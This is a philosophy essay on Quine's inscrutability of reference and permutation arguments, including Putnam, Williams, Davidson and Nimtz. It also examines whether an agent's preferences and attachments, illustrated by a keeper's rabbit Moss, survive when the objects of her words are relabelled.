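To pass this test, we can apply the proof to each world separately. For every world w, we choose a permutation f_w of the things that exist there and use it to change the referents and extensions at w. By the proof, every sentence keeps its truth value at w, so each sentence is true at exactly the same worlds as before.

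The same permutation may not work in every world, because some things don't exist in all of them. In a world where the Moon never formed, nothing can trade places with it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam avoided this problem by letting the permutation depend on the world. Applied to Reynolds's example, Putnam's method moves London, Everest and the Moon in worlds where all three exist, and in other worlds it leaves everything in place.

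Putnam's best-known illustration, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), uses the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He gives "cat" and "mat" new extensions that depend on what kind of world we consider, and leaves the interpretation of "is on" unchanged.

| Kind of world | "cat" is true of | "mat" is true of | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
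| Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The last row is false because cherries don't sit on quarks. The sentence has the same truth value in each row on its ordinary reading, so its truth condition hasn't changed. In the actual world there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, so under these definitions "cat" is true of cherries. Putnam designed the definitions for one sentence, and they can change the truth values of others. "A cat is asleep" would be false in the actual world, because no cherry is asleep. A permutation at each world avoids this problem because it changes all the predicates together.

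Using a separate permutation for each world can change the truth values of sentences that follow one thing from world to world. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, each containing only two rabbits, Moss and Fern, and that in both worlds Moss is asleep and Fern is awake. If we swap the rabbits only in world 2, "is asleep" is true of Moss in world 1 and of Fern in world 2. Consider the sentence "Something that is asleep might have been awake", spoken in world 1. On the old scheme it is false, because the only sleeper, Moss, is asleep in both worlds. On the new scheme it is true, because "is awake" is true of Moss in world 2. If we swap the rabbits in both worlds, "is asleep" is true of Fern in both, and the sentence is false again.

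A language that contains such sentences therefore needs a single permutation for all worlds, which brings back the problem of things that don't exist at every world. Williams deals with this by putting everything that could exist into one domain, recording which things exist at which worlds, and permuting the whole domain. On the new scheme, "exists" applies at each world to the proxies of the things that exist there. If f maps every actual thing to a merely possible one, "London exists" is still true, even though "London" refers to something that doesn't actually exist.

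Vann McGee objects to permutation arguments because he thinks that at any world a word can refer only to things that exist at that world. Williams sees no reason for this restriction, since "Beethoven" refers to a composer who no longer exists. Even if McGee is right, a single permutation will still work if it swaps only things that exist in exactly the same worlds, though this leaves far fewer reference schemes to choose from.

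English also has words that are neither names nor simple predicates, such as the adverb "fast". To include them, Williams uses a framework due to the American philosopher David Lewis. The meaning of a sentence is its truth value at each world and time, and the meaning of a name is the object it refers to at each world and time. Other meanings are functions. "Runs" takes the meaning of a name to the meaning of a sentence, and "fast" takes the meaning of a verb to the meaning of a longer verb phrase. Williams then gives a rule for each kind of meaning:

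- The meaning of a sentence stays the same.
- The new meaning of a name comes from applying f to its referent.
- If the old meaning of any other expression takes m to n, its new meaning takes the new version of m to the new version of n.

The old meaning of "runs" takes the old meaning of "Moss" to the truth condition of "Moss runs". The new meaning of "runs" takes the new meaning of "Moss" to the same truth condition, because the rule for sentences leaves truth conditions unchanged. The new meaning of "fast" takes the new meaning of "runs" to the new meaning of "runs fast", which takes the new meaning of "Moss" to the old truth condition of "Moss runs fast". The same reasoning applies to anything the grammar can build, including sentences with tenses and words like "necessarily".

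Williams extends the result to words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. Because no permutation changes the meanings of sentences, he can use different permutations on different occasions. "London" might refer to London in one conversation and to Paris in the next, and "I" might always refer to London, whoever is speaking. Every sentence would still have its usual truth condition on each occasion. So truth conditions don't settle what a name refers to, or even whether it refers to the same thing as it did a minute ago.

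Keeping truth conditions the same also limits what proxy functions can do. Quine concluded that our overall theory of the world requires only that the world have a certain structure, whatever objects it contains. Greimann disagrees. Suppose we replace each physical object with the region of space and time that it fills, so that "Fido is a dog" now means that Fido's region is the region of a dog. Nothing is the region of a dog unless a dog fills it. Quine could introduce a single unanalysed predicate for these regions, "dogizes", but a region would still dogize only if a dog filled it, so the reinterpreted sentence can't be true in a world without dogs. This is a good objection to the idea that a theory could do without its original objects, but not to the claim that "dog" might refer to regions, since that claim requires the truth condition to stay the same.

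### Where the result fails

The result assumes that a reference scheme need only give each sentence the right truth condition. Some philosophers require more. Scott Soames, for example, holds that sentences express structured propositions, which have objects and properties as parts. On this view, "Moss runs" expresses something like the pair ⟨Moss, running⟩. After a permutation, it expresses something like ⟨f(Moss), being the proxy of something that runs⟩. These propositions are true in the same worlds but have different parts, so the permutation has changed which proposition the sentence expresses.

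Someone might try to repair the argument by changing the rule that joins objects and properties into propositions, so that it first applies f⁻¹ to the referent and makes the matching change to the property. Williams considers this a cheat. The rule is part of the framework for stating reference schemes, so a scheme can't legitimately change it.

So the permutation argument fails if we know which structured proposition each sentence expresses. Williams asks how anyone could know this. We could say that speakers utter "Moss runs" when they believe the structured proposition ⟨Moss, running⟩, but then we would have to explain what makes it true that they believe that proposition and not its permuted counterpart. Williams argues that Lewis's and Robert Stalnaker's accounts of belief can't explain this, because they don't distinguish between propositions that are true in the same worlds. The view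 that sentences express structured propositions therefore replaces a question about words with one about beliefs, which may or may not be easier to answer.

The argument also runs into trouble in the theory of meaning developed by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. This is surprising, because Davidson accepted the permutation argument. For him, a theory of meaning for French is a set of axioms about French words from which we can derive a statement for each French sentence, such as:

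"Londres est jolie" is true if and only if London is pretty.

Now permute the axioms. "Londres" refers to f(London), and "est jolie" is true of x if and only if f⁻¹(x) is pretty. From these we can derive:

"Londres est jolie" is true if and only if f⁻¹(f(London)) is pretty.

To get from here to the original statement, we have to cancel f⁻¹ against f. This step is mathematically trivial, but the usual version of Davidson's theory doesn't permit it, because it allows only derivations that follow a fixed procedure. The theory is restricted in this way because of a problem raised by John Foster. If we could use any logical or mathematical step, we could also derive that "Londres est jolie" is true if and only if London is pretty and everything is identical to itself. This is correct, but it doesn't give the meaning of the French sentence. Williams, in *Permutations and Foster Problems*, argues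 that the principle needed to make the permutation argument work in Davidson's theory also brings Foster's problem back. In his thesis he suggests that the theory probably faces both problems or neither.

John Wallace proposed adding an axiom that describes the proxy function, which would make the cancellation legitimate. Reynolds objects that the theory then gives two statements for each sentence, and that these are not equally good translations. Suppose f(London) is Mount Everest, and someone sees that London is foggy but also gets strong evidence that Everest has never existed. She would still accept "London is foggy", but not "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", because she would think that "f(London)" refers to nothing. Putnam's device makes the two sentences true in exactly the same worlds, but someone who has stopped believing in Everest would no longer believe this. Reynolds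 considers a repair, on which f(London) is Everest if Everest exists and London otherwise, but he points out that one can still draw extra conclusions from the longer sentence, such as that something is f(London).

This is a strong objection to Quine's version of the argument, since his evidence for a translation is the circumstances in which people accept and reject sentences. It doesn't affect the proof about truth conditions, which compares reference schemes and doesn't require anyone to accept a sentence containing "f".

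Davidson's theory can resist the permutation argument only if something about the speaker favours "London is pretty" over the longer statement with f⁻¹ and f. Williams doubts that the evidence in Davidson's later work can do this. In that work, Davidson starts with which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, and works out from these preferences how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and wants it to be true. His method always gives logically equivalent sentences the same degree of belief and the same degree of desire, so "London is pretty" gets the same numbers as "London is pretty and everything is identical to itself". Evidence too coarse to tell these two apart seems unlikely to exclude the permuted axioms.

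## Whether a preference survives when its objects are relabelled

The invariance proof is about sentences, and a preference isn't a sentence. To find out whether the keeper's preference survives a new reference scheme, we first have to settle what she is ranking. She might rank possible worlds, with those where Moss lives above those where Moss dies. She might rank sentences, with "Moss lives" above "Moss dies". Or she might rank objects, with Moss above the other animals.

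### Worlds, sentences and things

Suppose a keeper with a rabbit called Moss wanted the sentence "Moss lives" to be true, whatever it meant. She could stay indoors, let a fox take the rabbit, and rename her dog Moss. The sentence would then be true, but nobody who cares about the rabbit would settle for that. A ranking of sentences is good evidence of what someone wants, and Davidson's later work starts from such rankings. But deriving a ranking of worlds from it requires a reference scheme.

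A ranking of objects looks more promising, because people say that they want a rabbit or a beer. Objectualists take this talk literally and hold that some attitudes have a thing or a property as their whole content. Propositionalists hold that the content is always a proposition, for example that the speaker drink a beer.

Sinhababu (2015) defends propositionalism in *Advantages of Propositionalism* with an example in which Jenny wants to make love to Johnny Depp and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If the content of each desire is just Depp, Jenny and Charles desire the same thing, which seems wrong. Knowing only the objects of someone's desires also isn't enough to predict what they will do. Jenny wants to eat chocolate, wear a diamond necklace and keep a goldfish in her aquarium, and a list of those three objects doesn't explain why she never tries to wear the chocolate.

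Paul Thagard, an objectualist, argues that a hungry animal wants food, not that it should have food, because most mammals can't represent themselves or abstract relations such as causation. Sinhababu replies that desires don't require such representations. Whatever makes the dog Rover try to eat the meat, and not mate with it, is enough to make his desire a desire to eat it. The same reply works for value functions, which describe what an agent wants without requiring it to represent whole worlds.

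*Limits of Propositionalism*, a reply to Sinhababu, raises a difficulty for both sides. It imagines a tamer Jenny, who only wants to talk with Depp. Even "Jenny desires that she talk with Depp" doesn't quite give the content of her desire, because she wouldn't be satisfied if he were rude to her. Similarly, Charles might not want Depp covered in wasabi. Assigning numbers to complete worlds avoids this problem, because the world where Depp is rude can have a lower number than the world where he is charming.

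The two sides are close on desire. The reply grants that if desires serve to motivate people and to settle when they are satisfied, desires are probably always propositional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* states that a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the agent wants it to be. Lycan's *In What Sense is Desire a Propositional Attitude?* lists several ways in which the content of a desire works differently from that of a belief, but still concludes that desires are propositional. The serious disagreement is about love and fear, which may have objects in a way that desires don't.

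### The same numbers on the same worlds

Take an agent who cares about nothing except how many rabbits there are. Her value function gives each world the number of things that satisfy "rabbit" there. Now choose a permutation f_w of the things that exist at each world w, and change the extension of every predicate to match. Write |rabbit|_w for the old extension of "rabbit" at w, and V* for the value function that the same instruction, "count the things that satisfy 'rabbit'", defines on the new scheme. Then:

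V*(w) = the number of things f_w(a) such that a is in |rabbit|_w = the number of things in |rabbit|_w = V(w)

The middle step holds because f_w is one-to-one, so different rabbits have different proxies. The table shows three worlds. In world 1 the permutation swaps Moss with Rex and Fern with the gate, in world 2 it swaps Moss with Rex, and in world 3 it maps everything to itself.

| World | What exists there | "Rabbit" on the old scheme | "Rabbit" on the new scheme | Value on both |
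|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moss, Fern, Rex, the gate | Moss, Fern | Rex, the gate | 2 |
| 2 | Moss, Rex, the gate | Moss | Rex | 1 |
| 3 | Rex, the gate | nothing | nothing | 0 |

The ranking and every choice are therefore the same too. Suppose she can have world 2 for certain, or a 0.6 chance of world 1 with world 3 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and world 2 has a value of 1, so she takes the gamble on either scheme. Her credences don't change either, because they also belong to worlds.

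We could also have reached the result without counting. We can build the sentence "There are exactly two rabbits" from "rabbit", identity, "not", "and" and the quantifiers. By the invariance proof, it is true at the same worlds on both schemes, and those are the worlds to which she gives the number 2. The same reasoning covers any value function that depends only on which sentences are true at a world. For example, an agent might want rabbits three times as much as she dislikes foxes, or want them only in dry years, or want one of them, called Moss, to outlive the others.

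Relabelling has not made the agent want dogs and gates, though the fourth column might suggest it. We can test this by giving her another dog. Let world 4 be just like world 1 except that it also contains a second dog, Bess, and let the permutation leave Bess alone. The things that satisfy "rabbit" on the new scheme are still Rex and the gate, so the value is still 2 and the agent will make no effort to get Bess. If we add a third rabbit, the value rises to 3. On the new scheme, "rabbit" is true of each rabbit's proxy, not of every dog or gate, and there are always exactly as many proxies as rabbits.

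The numbers could easily have changed, even though we never changed the worlds they belong to. An instruction such as "count the things that satisfy 'rabbit'" mentions a word, so the count can depend on what that word is true of.

### Relabelling only the goal word

If we give "rabbit" its new extension and leave all the other words alone, the preferences of the agent who only counts rabbits still don't change, because the new extension has as many members as the old one and she uses no other predicate. Most goals involve other predicates too. Suppose she wants as many rabbits as possible to be in the hutch. In world 1 both rabbits are there, Rex is by the stove and the gate is on its hinges, so world 1 has the value 2 on the ordinary scheme. If "rabbit" is now true of Rex and the gate but "is in the hutch" keeps its old extension, world 1 has the value 0.

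The same thing happens with the keeper on the night of the fox, when shutting the gate had an expected value of 9 and staying indoors had 8. Suppose an interpreter decides that "Moss", in the sentence expressing her wish, refers to Rex, and changes nothing else. Rex sleeps by the stove, safe from the fox, so on this interpretation her wish comes true whatever she does about the gate. Going out still has an expected value of 9, because she gets wet, but staying in now has 10, so the interpreter should expect her to stay in, when in fact she goes out.

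To repair the interpretation, the interpreter has to change "lives" as well, so that it is true of Rex in exactly the worlds where Moss lives. The totals are then 9 and 8 again. The interpreter also has to make the same changes in her beliefs, because they contain the same words. She believes that if the gate is open and the fox comes, Moss will die. If "Moss" refers to the rabbit in the belief and to the dog in the wish, the belief gives her no reason to do anything about the gate.

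So her behaviour counts against reinterpreting one word alone, but not against reinterpreting the whole language, however bizarre the new referents are.

### Three short lives or two long ones

The stage reading of "gavagai" isn't a proxy function, so the invariance proof doesn't cover an agent who counts stages, and she may choose differently from one who counts rabbits.

Option A is three rabbits that live for two years each, and option B is two rabbits that live for four years each. Anyone who wants the most whole rabbits prefers A, by 3 to 2. If each life is divided into year-long stages, A has 3 × 2 = 6 stages and B has 2 × 4 = 8, so anyone who wants the most stages prefers B. A preference for more rabbits is therefore different from a preference for more rabbit stages, even though rabbits and their stages are always found together.

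Quine's way of translating "the same" for stages removes the difference. If the agent counts all the stages of one rabbit as one, A has three and B has two, so she prefers A. Conversely, an agent who counts each whole rabbit once for every year it lives gets 6 for A and 8 for B.

| Things counted | Counting rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rabbits | Once for each rabbit | 3 | 2 | A |
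| Yearly stages | Once for each rabbit the stages belong to | 3 | 2 | A |
| Yearly stages | Once for each stage | 6 | 8 | B |
| Whole rabbits | Once for each year a rabbit lives | 6 | 8 | B |

If she takes B, an observer can reject the rule that gives each rabbit a single point, provided that she cares about nothing else that differs between the options. But neither B nor any other choice could show whether she counts stages or counts long-lived animals several times over, because the last two rows rank every possible pair of options the same way.

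Even the length of a stage makes no difference. With monthly stages the totals are 72 and 96, twelve times the yearly figures, and multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison of expected values. If she also dislikes getting wet, an interpreter who switches to months has to multiply the disvalue of a wet coat by twelve too.

Undetached parts work the same way. If each rabbit is divided in thought into one-gram pieces, one rabbit of five kilograms has 5,000 pieces, and two rabbits of two kilograms each have 4,000 in total. An agent who counts each piece separately, rather than counting all the pieces of one animal as one, prefers the one big rabbit. Her choices would match those of someone who counts whole rabbits and weights them by size.

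### Refusing a duplicate

An agent who only counts rabbits doesn't mind which rabbits she has, but most people who keep a rabbit do. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a well-known defence of minding in this way in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which describes a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable would replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. Cohen treasured a worn eraser that he had carried through his career. In a passage quoted in Nebel (2021), *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, he argues that anyone who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly better one treats the first as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

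A good test for this attitude is to offer the keeper a rabbit exactly like Moss, on condition that Moss dies. An agent who loves only Moss's qualities has no reason to refuse. Nebel compares this attitude to Diotima's speech in Plato's *Symposium*, which on one reading makes beauty itself, rather than any beautiful person, the proper object of love.

Whether an agent values a rabbit for its own sake, rather than for what she can get with it, doesn't settle whether she would have reason to regret its replacement by an equally valuable one. Nobody minds losing one $10 bill and finding another, and the obvious explanation is that money is only a means. But Nebel imagines someone who values a dress for its own sake because Princess Diana owned it. She loses it but acquires another of Diana's dresses, equally valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that she has much more to regret than the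 person who lost the $10 bill.

A refusal is also evidence of attachment only if we know what the keeper is trying to avoid. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) traces the reason for keeping things to psychological attachment, which is painful to sever. If the keeper wanted only to avoid that pain, she would not object to a swap made while she slept that she never discovered. If she wants Moss to live, the secret swap is at least as bad as an open one.

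*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) explains why it is difficult to express her refusal as a ranking of worlds. Someone with Cohen's attitude prefers whichever of x and y already exists. If the keeper had raised the duplicate from birth, she would refuse to exchange it for Moss. So if we list the outcomes as "has Moss" and "has the duplicate", she seems to rank each above the other. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman avoid the contradiction by giving people a family of rankings, one for each starting point. Frederic Schick instead describes the outcomes in more detail, as Schwarz did to make sense of Emily's refusal to swap her mug.

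Possible worlds are already as fine-grained as Schick needs, because they include the past. A single value function can assign 10 to the world where the keeper starts with Moss and keeps her, 10 to the world where she starts with the duplicate and keeps it, and 4 to each world where she swaps one for the other. A keeper with this value function refuses both swaps.

Nebel warns that Schick's method would excuse almost any inconsistency, since we can always treat the same option under two descriptions as two different outcomes. John Broome has argued that consistency rules out nothing until we make a substantive judgement about which differences a person may reasonably care about. The death of a loved rabbit is clearly one of those differences, but the numbers that represent her refusal don't justify that refusal.

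Cohen's own account is harder to fit into one value function. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, says that Cohen in effect gives each existing valuable thing some extra value on top of its intrinsic value. Suppose the extra value is 3, statue X has an intrinsic value of 10, and possible replacements Y and Z would have 12 and 14. While X exists it counts for 13, so we should replace it with Z but not with Y. If somebody wrongly replaces it with Y, Y then counts for 15, so it should stay, and in retrospect the exchange even seems to have been a gain. Bader points out that we would have to lament the replacement beforehand and be glad of it afterwards.

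The history in which Y replaces X and stays has the value 12 when evaluated before the replacement and 15 when evaluated afterwards. We can avoid this inconsistency by subtracting 3 for each statue that anyone destroys, at whatever time we evaluate the history.

| History | Final statue | Cost of destruction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X stays | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Z replaces X | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Y replaces X | 12 | 3 | 9 |
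| Y replaces X, then Z replaces Y | 14 | 6 | 8 |

This value function leads to the same choices as Cohen's extra value. At the start it ranks Z over X and X over Y, and once Y has replaced X it ranks keeping Y above replacing it again. But its evaluation of each choice doesn't change with time. Choosing Y was and remains a mistake, and another replacement would make things worse.

Bader has a more basic objection, which a fixed value function doesn't answer. Cohen wanted to say that valuable things themselves matter, not only the value in them, and assigning them more value doesn't express that. Bader thinks it more promising to treat such things as having a status that people should respect. The two views could lead to different choices. If the keeper considers only how bad each death is, she should kill Moss to save two other rabbits she loves as much. If she thinks Moss's status forbids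 it, she will refuse. A ranking of worlds can also represent that refusal, because worlds differ in who does the killing, but only if we allow her to care about that difference.

It is also unclear how much the usual examples prove. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that our judgements about Cohen's cases fit standard views of value as well as they fit his, and that a different case, Mirrored Histories, is needed to favour his view.

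### One thing in every world

Replacing Moss with a duplicate is easy to confuse with reinterpreting "Moss" to refer to a proxy, but only the replacement changes what happens, because a rabbit dies. The keeper's refusal therefore survives relabelling, as the counting preference did. If an interpreter makes "Moss" refer to the cosmic complement of Moss and adjusts the other words to match, the keeper still refuses the same swap. The interpreter now says that she refuses to let one enormous object "die", in the new sense of the word, in exchange for another.

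To describe attachment, or anything else that involves following one thing from world to world, we need to use the same permutation in every world. If the permutation varies, so that "Moss" refers to Rex in one world and to the gate in the next, the keeper's value function stays the same, but there may be no single thing that she wants to live. If the permutation is fixed, that thing is the proxy of Moss, which "lives", in the new sense, in exactly the worlds where Moss lives.

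The stage reading also fits her refusal. On that reading, she wants tomorrow to contain a rabbit stage that goes together with tonight's. The duplicate's stages would resemble tonight's as closely as Moss's own would, so she would accept the swap if she grouped stages by resemblance. She refuses because she groups them only when they belong to one continuous life. As with the short and long lives, her choices reveal her rule for what counts as the same rabbit, but not whether she applies it to animals or to stages.

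A ranking of possible worlds may be unable to express one kind of attachment. Suppose a different rabbit had been in Moss's place from the start, and everything else, described in general terms, was just as it is. Philosophers disagree about whether that is another possible world or only the actual one under a confusing description. If it is another world, the keeper can rank it lower. Otherwise she has nothing to rank, although she may feel that she would have lost something. In either case, nobody can offer her this choice, because an offer has to distinguish the two rabbits somehow, such as by saying that one is in the hutch and the other is in a crate.

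### Loving Moss

*Limits of Propositionalism* concedes desire to the propositionalists and bases its case against them on liking, loving, fearing and hating. These attitudes can have propositions as their content, as when someone fears that a dog has been hurt, but they can also just have an object. We use attitudes of the second kind all the time to explain what people do. Bill goes to the bar because he has heard that John will be there and he loves John. John goes because he has heard that Bill will be there and he hates Bill. Sinhababu would treat "Bill loves John" as shorthand for a fuller statement about what Bill wants or likes to be the case, but admits he has no general formula for supplying that statement.

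The grammar of such sentences doesn't settle the matter. Mendelovici's *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects* (2017) distinguishes what mental states really are from their superficial character, so a love that looks like a relation to an animal could really be something else.

If the keeper's love really is a relation to an animal, the invariance result doesn't cover it, because the result applies only to things with truth conditions and a rabbit has none. The sentence "The keeper loves Moss" will still be true on the new scheme, since "loves" is reinterpreted along with everything else. But an objectualist will say that the keeper loves the rabbit itself, not the rest of the universe.

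The keeper's love for the rabbit Moss leads her to shut the gate, refuse the duplicate and sit up with Moss when the rabbit is ill. It does this through desires that certain things be so. Those desires all survive relabelling, so her love gives the objectualist no new behaviour to cite. Anyone who thinks her love picks out the rabbit and not its proxy has to find the difference in something other than what she would choose.

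## From many reference schemes to no fact of the matter

The invariance proof shows that a great many reference schemes agree on every truth condition, but not that no fact makes one of them right. To get from the proof to the inscrutability of reference, Quine needs three premises:

- Use: only the way speakers use whole sentences could settle what their words refer to.
- Fit: if a reference scheme fits this use, so does every scheme we can make from it by relabelling the objects.
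- No hidden facts: where nothing settles a matter, there is no fact about it.

If these are all true, there is no fact about whether "rabbit" is true of rabbits or of their cosmic complements.

By "use", Quine and Davidson mean observable behaviour, such as assenting to a sentence when a rabbit runs past, described without mentioning what the speaker means or intends. In his thesis, Williams points out that a premise like Use combines two claims, that all the evidence concerns whole sentences and that only fit with the evidence makes one scheme better than another. Someone could accept the first and still think that one scheme is better because it is simpler or sorts things by more natural properties.

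### Does every relabelled scheme fit?

Reynolds uses Mount Everest, London's proxy in the earlier example, to attack Fit. Someone who stopped believing in Everest would still accept "London is foggy" but would not accept the relabelled sentence. Reynolds thinks Quine's argument depends on the idea that all evidence for reference is evidence for translation. So if the relabelled scheme yields worse translations, Quine can't conclude that the two schemes have equal support.

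One repair Reynolds considers is Quine's recommendation to replace names with predicates in scientific language, so that "London is foggy" becomes "The thing that Londonizes is foggy". This doesn't help, because the relabelled sentence still implies that exactly one thing "f(London)-izes", and someone who no longer believes that Everest exists will deny that.

We could instead choose proxies that nobody doubts, such as numbers. Let London's proxy be 1, Everest's 2 and the Moon's 3, let each number n have n + 3 as its proxy, and leave everything else alone. London, Everest and the Moon are then not proxies for anything, so the quantifiers have to skip them. But Quine held that stubborn enough experience could lead us to revise any belief, even a mathematical one. The conclusion would also be much weaker, because "London" could refer only to London or to something whose existence no experience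 could properly make us doubt.

Even if f is defined so that London is its own proxy when Everest doesn't exist, the relabelled sentence still has extra consequences, such as that something is f(London). Alexander George suggested to Reynolds that these have nothing to do with reference. If f maps everything to itself, "London" still refers to London, but the relabelled sentence still has the extra consequences. Reynolds replies that Quine can't ignore bad translations when his argument relies on translation. To do so, Quine would have to separate evidence about reference from evidence about translation, but he holds that sentences are the smallest units of language that connect directly with evidence.

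George's example suggests a way to defend Fit. The extra consequences come from the sentence we use to state the truth condition, not from the scheme. So we can leave out translation and say that a scheme fits a speaker's use if it gives her sentences the right truth conditions. The invariance proof then supports Fit directly. But truth conditions are sets of possible worlds, which Quine distrusted, and this defence also assumes that use determines them.

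Davidson had his own version of Fit. He claimed that if a theory of truth for a speaker's language is satisfactory in the light of all the relevant evidence, then so is any theory we get from it by a permutation. In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman finds this far from self-evident, because interpreters don't read theories of truth directly off the world but use them as parts of larger theories of behaviour. His warning is fair, since relabelling the keeper's wish without her beliefs led to a wrong prediction about the gate. But an interpreter who relabels both makes the same predictions as before, so the permutation principle holds for predictions of what she will choose.

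Formal critics raise a different problem for proxy functions. A theory of elephants might contain the axiom that they never fly, and a theory of ants the axiom that each is a queen, a worker or a larva. The predicates of the two theories don't match, so we can't exchange elephants for ants just by pairing the animals off. We have to construct a third theory, which is about ants but has the structure of the elephant theory. The critics are right about this, but Quine's rule already constructs such a theory. "Never flies" becomes true of the proxies of things that never fly, and the ants that serve as proxies don't have to be like elephants in any other way.

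The critics also observe that replacement doesn't always work in both directions. Set theory can define stand-ins for the numbers, but arithmetic can't define stand-ins for all the sets. Replacing numbers with sets also lets us ask whether 7 is a member of 9, which made no sense in arithmetic. This counts against the idea that a theory can exchange its objects with no side effects. It matters less for inscrutability, since the language of arithmetic still can't express the new question, which we ask in the richer theory that describes the replacement.

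The most ambitious form of the criticism uses quantum mechanics. Critics argue that proxies have properties the original theory doesn't mention, and they compare these to hidden variables, unmeasured quantities that would make quantum theory incomplete. Most experiments count against hidden variables. But relabelling doesn't give electrons any new quantities. If "electron" came to refer to elephants, "is diffracted" would be true of the elephants that stand in for diffracted electrons, and the elephants' behaviour wouldn't change.

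The critics are right that Quine rarely described the theory in which we define the proxy function. That theory has to cover both the old objects and the new ones. This may seem to require one intended scheme from which to construct the others, and if reference is inscrutable there is no such scheme. Williams avoids the problem by stating Fit as the general claim that whenever an assignment of referents makes the right sentences true, so does its permuted variant. We can prove this without picking out an intended assignment.

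### Tigers, shadows and surfaces

Fit is much harder to defend if use includes more than the truth conditions of sentences. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, accepts that only behaviour fixes reference but argues that behaviour rules out nearly all proxies.

Some utterances depend on the speaker's surroundings. A change in the weather will make her stop asserting "It's raining", but nothing nearby will make her stop asserting "Tigers are carnivores". Nimtz argues that because this difference is observable, a proxy has to be present in the same situations as the original object. Many utterances also depend on only part of the scene, as when a hiker doesn't shout "A tiger!" because the tiger is behind him. So the proxy also has to be in the same place as the original.

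Nimtz then argues that a predicate must apply to things of one kind. Nothing in how people learn or use "tiger" suggests that it is true of one tiger's nose and another's centre of gravity. This requirement also rules out Putnam's scheme, on which "cat" is true of cats in some worlds and cherries in others. Finally, behaviour depends on causes, so if the original object can cause things, its proxy must be able to as well.

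| Proxies for tigers | Nimtz's reason for rejecting them |
|---|---|
| Numbers or cosmic complements | They aren't in the situation |
| Shadows | They aren't in the same place as the tigers |
| A whisker of one tiger, the nose of another | They aren't all of one kind |
| Centres of gravity | They don't cause anything |
| Surfaces or textures | None |

Tiger surfaces remain possible referents of "tiger" because Quine and Davidson individuate causes coarsely, so a tiger and its surface can count as the same cause. Nimtz concludes that "tiger" refers to tigers, or their surfaces, or their textures, so reference is at worst blurred.

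Behaviour alone probably does not support these conditions. Suppose "tiger" is true of the cosmic complements of tigers, and "is here" is reinterpreted to match. "A tiger is here" keeps its old truth condition, so the speaker still asserts it when she sees a tiger and stops when the tiger leaves. To exclude the complement, Nimtz also needs the principle that if the use of a word depends on part of a scene, the word refers to something in that part. That is a claim about how behaviour fixes reference, and nobody can observe it in the behaviour itself.

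Quine can reject the principle. In a passage that Nimtz quotes, he writes that observation sentences would still be "keyed" to the same visual patches after a change of proxies, and he thinks this is all the evidence requires. The principle is harder for Davidson to reject, since he says that "in the simplest cases words and thoughts refer to what causes them". If he means this, he has given up the idea that only sentences matter, and he can't also say that "tiger" might just as well refer to something on the other side of the galaxy.

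### Facts that nothing settles

Someone who accepts both Use and Fit could still think there are hidden facts. Timothy Williamson thinks so about vague words. In his view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, though we can't find out what it is. Similarly, it might be a fact that "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not their complements, even though nothing in anyone's use of the word makes it so.

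The drawback is that facts about reference would no longer depend on other facts. If only use could settle what a word refers to, two speakers whose use was identical could still refer to different things, and nothing would explain the difference. Nimtz finds it hardly appealing to treat such facts as brute. It seems especially unattractive here because the candidates have so little in common. Williamson's hidden boundary for "bald" lies somewhere among men with thinning hair, whereas a hidden fact would have to make "rabbit" refer to rabbits rather than to numbers, mountains or galaxies.

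A better way to resist this conclusion may be to adopt a disquotational view of reference. On this view, "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" sums up everything about what the word refers to, and no relation between the word and the animals needs explaining. According to Nimtz, Quine himself ended up with something like this for his own language, and treated statements about what foreign words refer to as expressing a preference for one translation over another. Nimtz complains that this sidesteps the problem.

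### Relative to a background language

If reference is inscrutable in English too, then it seems to be inscrutable for the very words we use when we say that "gavagai" might refer to rabbits or to rabbit stages. Quine answers this worry in "Ontological Relativity" by arguing that we can say what a word refers to only relative to a background language, just as we can say where something is only relative to a system of coordinates. A linguist whose background language is English can say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, given her way of translating the local language. She can then ask what "rabbit" refers to, relative to some further language. Quine thinks that in practice we end this regress by taking the words of our mother tongue at face value.

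Davidson agreed that reference is inscrutable, but argued in "The Inscrutability of Reference" (1979) that making it relative doesn't help. González Hernández (2024) reconstructs the argument in *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo en la formulación*. To claim that ontology is relative, we have to say that on one theory "gavagai" names one kind of object and on another a different kind, which requires each theory to fix its own objects. But a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" fixes its reference only if "rabbit" has a fixed reference, and by the same argument it doesn't. Davidson writes that an arbitrary choice of scheme works only if the background language's own word "refers" "has somehow been nailed down", and no language meets that condition.

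González Hernández defends Quine by reading inscrutability as the claim that there is no absolute ontology, not as a limit on what we can know about ontology. On this reading, we can prefer one account of what there is without ruling out the others.

Quine and Davidson seem to expect different things from relativity. If a background language is supposed to give "gavagai" a definite referent, then Davidson is right, because translating it as "rabbit" only raises the same question about "rabbit". But a relative statement can be informative without fixing a referent. "The shop is a mile north of the station" is useful to a traveller even if nobody can say where the station is in absolute space. Similarly, the linguist's statement relates "gavagai" to "rabbit", and English speakers can use it.

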